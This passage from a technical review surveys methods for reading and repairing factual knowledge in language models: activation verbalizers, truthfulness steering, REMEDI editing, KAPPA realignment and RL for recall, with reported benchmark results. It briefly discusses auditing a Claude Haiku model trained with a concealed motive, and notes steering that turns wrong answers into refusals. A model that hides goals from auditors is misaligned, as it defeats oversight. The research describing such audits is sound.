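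The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might fill a description with its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first released in 2025, using two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions about hidden states. As a control, they gave the same kind of model the original text and the question but no hidden states.

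| Questions put to Llama 3 | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts, average of six types | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Home country of invented people, typical for the name | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Home country of invented people, assigned at random | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Invented home country of invented people | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On common facts, hidden states gave no advantage over the text. Li and colleagues trained the model under study, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of the invented people. LIT did well on these only when it could guess a person's country from the name. Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving the verbalizer facts that the model under study had never learned. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but LIT gave the answer that matched those facts 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact.

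Some of those answers may be guesses, because each type of fact had at most ten possible values. In a related test, a linear probe did about as well as LIT, so the facts may not have been easy to read from the hidden states. Still, the reversed test shows that a correct description isn't enough to establish what the other model knows.

Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions must also let a reconstructor recover the hidden state. Šekrst and Geld argue that this requirement doesn't guarantee truth, because a false sentence can identify a hidden state if the reconstructor has learned what the sentence stands for. In a synthetic test, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that jointly trained describer-reconstructor pairs did develop such private codes. In the Claude models, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made reconstruction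 only slightly worse, which suggests that reconstruction depended mainly on the description's ordinary meaning. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than when it read the text itself. The text was therefore not enough for the model to give these answers, although training may have made the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, better at inferring them. Longer training didn't always help, and the descriptions became less useful for dating books even as reconstruction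 of the hidden states improved, perhaps because the date contributes little to reconstruction.

The source of the knowledge is less certain in the Haiku audit. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the concealed motive, so its weights already contained the information the auditors were looking for. Its descriptions are evidence that the weights hold this information, but the hidden states may not have contained it during a particular reply. The control that Cywiński and colleagues used could help separate the two if researchers gave the same verbalizer hidden states from Haiku before it learned the motive. If the descriptions still mentioned the motive, the information would be coming from the verbalizer.

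## Methods for changing what a model states

A repair works only if it acts at the step where the fact is lost. For example, switching off the attention heads that copy a user's opinion does not help when the user gave no opinion. No repair of this kind helps if the weights never stored the fact. The table matches each kind of failure to a repair, and its rows on cutoffs, copied statements and declining to answer draw on experiments described earlier.

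| Kind of failure | Repair | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question doesn't retrieve a stored fact | Train the model to recall facts by thinking | 60% → 70% right on trivia questions | A training run, and possibly more guessing |
| The model repeats a common misconception | Steer it towards truthful answers | 55 → 85 on a score for truthful, informative answers | In the same model, 83% → 75% on academic questions |
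| The hidden state encodes the right option, but the output doesn't follow it | Realign the hidden state, or choose the answer with a probe | 57% → 74% on multiple-choice questions | Labelled examples for each task |
| The scores all fall on one side of the cutoff | Move the cutoff | 50% → 81% in a small model | Works only if all questions share the same possible answers |
| The model ignores a fact in the prompt | Edit the hidden state at the subject's name | 55% → 71% right on people's occupations | Changes other things the model says about the subject |
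| A false statement in the prompt outweighs a stored fact | Prune the heads that copy it | 50% → 94% stored answers | The model may ignore true statements too |
| The model answers or declines at the wrong times | Use a policy that reads the model's components | 69% → 81% right decisions | Labelled examples and access to hidden states |

### How steering works

Steering changes a hidden state *h* by adding a direction *v*, scaled by a strength α:

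*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Researchers usually find *v* from contrasting examples. To steer towards truthfulness, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) pairs each question with a correct answer and, separately, with an incorrect one. The simplest way to get *v* from these examples is to subtract the average hidden state for the incorrect answers from the average for the correct ones. Averaging over many questions cancels most of what is specific to any one question.

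In the basketball example, the final hidden state was (1.5, 2.5, 2.5), and the logit for "baseball" was 2 higher than the logit for "basketball". Suppose the average hidden state is (1.2, 0.9, 1.5) for correct answers and (0.9, 1.1, 1.1) for incorrect ones, so that *v* is (0.3, −0.2, 0.4). The readout direction is (2, −2, 0), so each unit of α raises the logit for "basketball" relative to "baseball" by 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.

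| α | Hidden state | Logit, basketball | Logit, baseball | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 5.5 | 7.5 | −2 |
| 1 | (1.8, 2.3, 2.9) | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1 |
| 2 | (2.1, 2.1, 3.3) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (2.4, 1.9, 3.7) | 8.5 | 7.5 | +1 |

The answer changes once α exceeds 2. This calculation is exact only for a vector added to the final hidden state. Most researchers add it at an earlier layer, and the later layers transform it.

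The same vector can also make right answers wrong. On a question about Babe Ruth, where "baseball" correctly leads by 2.5, an α of 3 would change the answer to "basketball". Steering can improve answers in general only if *v* represents something that right answers have in common, such as being true, rather than a particular sport. A large α also pushes the hidden state outside its normal range.

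### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) popularized steering towards truthful answers with *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI). They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of misconceptions, such as the idea that scholars once thought the Earth was flat. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones, and the best probe was 83% accurate.

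Li and colleagues report that probes are 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. This gap overstates how much the model knows but doesn't state, because a probe would be right half the time by guessing, while the model has to write a truthful answer.

Their method selects the *K* heads with the most accurate probes and changes the output of each while the model writes every token:

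new output = output + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. They tried various settings and chose 48 heads and an α of 15.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Without the second factor, a model could get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment". The table shows results for LLaMA-7B when each method could use 5% of the questions.

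| Method | Truthful × informative | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning on true and false answers | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Worked examples and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Worked examples were more effective than steering, and adding steering to them raised the score by only about 2 points. Steering helped more in models already trained to follow instructions. It raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna, both of which are based on LLaMA.

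In a separate comparison of directions on LLaMA-7B, the difference between average outputs gave a combined score of 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's direction and 31.2% for a random one. The probe's direction is the one that best separates true answers from false ones in training, so a direction that detects truth well doesn't necessarily work well for making the model give true answers.

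Steering may also have had more effect on how the model writes than on which answers it favours. In the experiment with 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B gave the truthful option the highest probability on 25.7% of multiple-choice questions before steering and 25.9% after it. With more data for finding the direction, the figure after steering was 28.8%.

### Truthfulness steering on newer models

A fixed α pushes every hidden state by the same amount, including those that already make a true statement likely. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) instead sets a target at each layer for how far the hidden state should extend along *v*, and makes the push proportional to the remaining distance. The method treats the layers as approximately linear to estimate how a push at one layer will affect later ones, and it balances reaching the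 target against keeping changes to the hidden state small.

The table gives the combined TruthfulQA score for four open models from 2024. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, before and after applying the new method.

| Model | No steering | ITI | New method | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6% | 47.5% | 67.8% | 51.9% → 48.8% |
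| Llama-3-8B | 46.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2% | 57.0% | 76.3% | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3% | 53.2% | 84.7% | 82.8% → 75.4% |

The original method helped two of these models slightly and made the other two slightly worse. The new method helped all four, but the two Qwen models lost more than 7 points on MMLU. A direction that represented only truth should not make a model worse at academic questions, so some of the gain may come from features specific to TruthfulQA, where the right answer often contradicts a popular belief.

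Steering did much worse on ordinary trivia. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 questions from TriviaQA. They computed a direction between the hidden states that preceded right and wrong answers, and added it at one layer just before the model began to reply. They tried six strengths, and none corrected any wrong answers in any model.

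The difference between the two benchmarks makes sense if steering can only help a model choose among answers it has already retrieved. A model has probably read both a popular misconception and its correction, so steering it towards truth can help it choose the correction. But a general direction from "wrong" to "right" doesn't contain the answer to an obscure trivia question.

The result may also exaggerate the failure. Random changes to hidden states should occasionally correct a wrong answer, so a correction rate of exactly zero suggests that the intervention at one layer and one token was too weak to change many answers. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a broader intervention might succeed.

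Another approach, called DoLa, changes the output probabilities instead of the hidden states. It gives higher scores to tokens whose probability grows by a larger factor between an earlier layer and the last one, on the assumption that later layers add factual knowledge. For example, if "Seattle" rises from 10% to 40% and "Olympia" from 1% to 20%, "Olympia" gets the higher score because its probability grew 20-fold, while that of "Seattle" grew fourfold.

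Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested DoLa on ten models in *Steering off Course*. It raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32% in the first Llama model, which DoLa's inventors had also tested, and from 23% to 26% in Pythia. Accuracy stayed the same in five models and fell in three, including Qwen 2 72B, where it dropped from 44% to 39%. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer did little to distinguish them.

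### Editing what a model represents about a subject

A model can also overlook a fact that the prompt supplies. For example, GPT-J read that Anita's law office serves a certain area and then described Anita as a nurse. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, developed a method called REMEDI that writes such a fact into the hidden state at the person's name:

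*h*′ = *h*_name + *W* *h*_fact + *b*

Here *h*_fact is the average hidden state over the words that state the fact. Training adjusts the matrix *W* and the vector *b* so that the edited model writes text consistent with the fact. If the fact is that John plays the oboe, the edit should make "the concert hall" a likely ending for "John went to work at". Training scores an edit by its effect on the output, so finding a direction that a probe could read is not enough. When the edit replaces an old fact, training also penalises the model for still stating the old one. A further penalty discourages changes to the words between the name and the answer.

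Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J one sentence from a person's biography and had it choose among 28 occupations. It chose correctly 55% of the time, and editing its hidden representations raised this to 71%. The edit used only the sentence already in the prompt, so it added no new information about the person. But the editor was trained on 5,000 biographies and may have learned from them how descriptions of people relate to occupations. If so, the edit did more than strengthen what GPT-J had already inferred.

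REMEDI was also tested on replacing well-known facts with false ones, such as changing the footballer Megan Rapinoe's sport to tennis. The edit made the false fact more probable than the true one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the prompt stated the false fact. These figures measure control rather than accuracy, because a model that ignores a false statement about Rapinoe gives the right answer. REMEDI can't recover a fact that the user doesn't know, since someone has to supply the fact to insert.

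The same method can predict when a model will ignore a statement in the prompt. Suppose the prompt states that London Bridge is in Arizona. Hernandez and colleagues compute the vectors that REMEDI would add for "located in Arizona" and "located in London", and take the dot product of each with the hidden state at "London Bridge". If the London vector gives the higher value, they predict that the model will ignore the statement.

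The correlation coefficient φ is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. REMEDI's predictions of the model's errors scored 0.24, higher than earlier probes but far below the 0.93 of a classifier trained directly on the model's failures. REMEDI's vectors controlled the model's answers effectively but were poor detectors of its errors, the opposite of the pattern for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2.

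### Realigning knowledge and prediction

If the hidden state distinguishes right from wrong answers along directions that hardly affect the output, a repair can copy that information into directions that affect it more. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) introduces a method called KAPPA that does this. KAPPA uses two linear probes trained on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts the right option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Each probe's directions span a subspace, which is a small part of the hidden state's space.

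Each probe gives every option a score. If **k** holds the knowledge scores and **p** the prediction scores, KAPPA changes the hidden state to

*h*′ = *h* + *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹(**k** − **p**)

where the columns of *W* are the prediction probe's directions. This is the smallest change that makes the prediction scores equal the knowledge scores. Suppose the knowledge scores for options A and B are 2 and 1, but the prediction scores are 0.5 and 3, so the model is about to choose B. The change raises A's prediction score by 1.5 and lowers B's by 2. If the two sets of scores already agree, the hidden state hardly moves. A fixed steering vector, by contrast, pushes equally hard on every question.

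The table shows accuracy when Park and colleagues applied KAPPA at six layers. BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes, and GSM8k contains math word problems.

| Model and benchmark | Original | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8k | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
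| Qwen3 14B, TruthfulQA | 71.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% |

These gains show that changing the hidden state along the prediction directions can change the answer. But in all these cases, choosing the probe's option would have been at least as accurate. Realignment would be more useful for open questions, which have no options to choose from. With probes trained on multiple-choice questions, however, KAPPA raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on open TruthfulQA questions only from 41.7% to 44.2%, and lowered it on GSM8k from 91.6% to 90.7%.

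The knowledge probe also showed little room for improvement on questions that mainly test knowledge. It was at most 0.2 points more accurate than either Llama or Qwen2.5 itself on social science, science and medical benchmarks, but about 20 points more accurate on TruthfulQA. A probe trained on TruthfulQA may partly learn features common to its right answers, such as rejecting a popular claim, even if the model doesn't know that those answers are right.

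Most probes transferred poorly to other benchmarks, as we would expect if each task has its own directions. Transfer worked best between similar tasks. For instance, probes trained on TruthfulQA raised Llama's agreement with the knowledge probe on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points.

### Training a model to recall

None of these methods makes a model better at retrieving a fact that the question does not elicit. Thinking before answering can help, so in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to think more effectively. The model tries to answer, and training makes the attempts that earn higher rewards more likely.

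The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the questions came from TriviaQA. An answer that exactly matched the reference earned 1 point, one that contained the reference among other words earned 0.5, and any other answer earned 0. A badly formatted reply lost 0.1. The model answered each question eight times, and training compared each reward with the average for that question. If one attempt earned 1 point and the other seven earned 0, the average was 0.125, so training strengthened the successful attempt by 0.875 and weakened each of the others by 0.125.

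If all eight attempts earned no reward, every difference was zero and the model learned nothing from the question. The training could therefore reinforce only answers the model already gave at least occasionally. This supports the view that the training improves access to stored facts more than it adds new ones.

The table shows two measures, recall and exact match. For recall, a separate language model extracts a single answer from the reply, and the reply counts as correct if that answer contains the reference answer. Exact match allows no additional words.

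| Test questions | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% → 70.0% | 36.5% → 63.6% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.7% → 34.9% | 6.0% → 18.2% |
| HotpotQA (several facts per question) | 25.5% → 27.6% | 7.5% → 17.0% |
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 3.5% → 4.1% | 1.8% → 3.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | Not applicable | 71.5% → 74.5% |

The exact-match gains are much larger because the model also learned to answer in the expected form. Recall better measures access to facts, and its improvement on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. The gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA matter more than the gain on TriviaQA because the model was not trained on the first two.

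Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successful reasoning raised TriviaQA recall to only 63.8%. Adding "think step-by-step" to the original model's prompt raised it to 61.2%. The same phrase raised GPT-5.2's recall from 90.8% to 91.5%, so even a much stronger model did not, by default, reason as well as it could.

It isn't clear how the trained model finds more answers. Its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often stated the right answer earlier instead of working towards it through related facts. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the most useful reasoning for recall may not look like a logical argument to a human reader.

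### Whether interpretation improves on simpler methods

Prompts and fine-tuning can change a model's answers without any theory of its hidden states. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods with steering in two Gemma 2 models. They chose 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the models include each concept while following unrelated instructions. A language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), how well it followed the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

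score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a reply that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the instruction scores zero. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in existing text.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.62 | Not tested |
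| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. The sparse autoencoders did poorly at both, which may be partly because of their labels. A language model wrote these labels, and Wu and colleagues note that they often described particular words instead of broader ideas.

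Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Steering with latents selected this way came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting still did better. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful in research than in products. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) attributes much of steering's poor reputation to unsuitable training data and the wrong choice of layer.

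A latent that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily good for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a latent's description to predict which texts would activate it, and steering by the AxBench score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30. If there were no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder would also be better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

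One method selects latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. One likely reason is that the interpretability score depends on which texts activate a latent, while steering depends on what the latent does to the output.

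AxBench doesn't test factual recall, and it favours prompting because a prompt can name the target concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. With factual questions, a user who doesn't know who makes the Volvo B58 can't put the answer in the prompt. The comparison by Li and colleagues is closer to this problem because neither the prompt nor the steering vector contained the answers to the test questions. Worked examples in the prompt still did better than steering.

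Output-level methods can also replace probes for detecting errors. In the experiments of Roy and colleagues, the average probability of the reply's tokens predicted whether the answer was right better than the probe did, in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.75 for token probability and 0.67 for the probe. However, the probe works before the model writes anything, so a system could use it to look up a fact before giving a wrong answer.

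Hidden states are most useful for diagnosis. For the model that answered YES to every question, comparing the probe with the output scores showed that moving the cutoff would be enough to fix the problem.

### Side effects

Steering that makes answers more truthful can make other text worse. Li and colleagues measured this by how well the steered models predicted ordinary web text. In Vicuna, the average loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so perplexity roughly doubled. In LLaMA-7B, it rose from 2.16 to 2.48, an increase in perplexity of nearly 40%. In AxBench, stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well with every method.

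Methods that change what a model states can also raise or lower its accuracy on other facts. An older method called ActAdd raised Qwen2.5-14B's combined TruthfulQA score by less than 3 points but lowered its MMLU accuracy from 79% to 61%. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2%, although Li and colleagues had found the directions using only TruthfulQA. A single measure of truthfulness can't show whether a method will raise or lower accuracy on other facts.

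REMEDI doesn't affect facts about other subjects, because it edits only the model's representation of one name while the model runs. ROME, which edits the model's weights, changed facts about related subjects in about 21% of cases. But REMEDI can also change facts about the subject that are associated with the edited one. When Hernandez and colleagues used it to make the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field opera, the model's output also gave his birthplace as Venice, because the model had learned to associate opera with Italy.

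The effect on abstention is harder to judge, because a model can be truthful without being useful. As Li and colleagues increased α, LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often. This is the right response to some TruthfulQA questions, but the benchmark also counts it as truthful when the model could have answered. In Vicuna, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 56% to 89%, but the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, judging by the combined scores. Steering had turned some wrong answers into refusals, which are safer but still don't state the fact.

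KAPPA might make a model abstain more often when it should. About half of the questions in BBQ don't contain enough information to answer, so the right option for those questions is "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B chose this option only 13 to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probe chose it 38 to 51% of the time. Following the probe should therefore lead the model to give fewer unsupported answers, but whether it also abstains when the text supports an answer can't be determined from overall accuracy.

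Training for recall could lead a model to make up more answers. Ma and Hewitt's reward is zero for both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, so it encourages guessing. Their accuracy measures also score the two responses the same, so they can't show whether the trained model makes up more answers. Penalising wrong answers would reduce guessing, but it might also discourage the uncertain attempts that reveal facts the model can recall.
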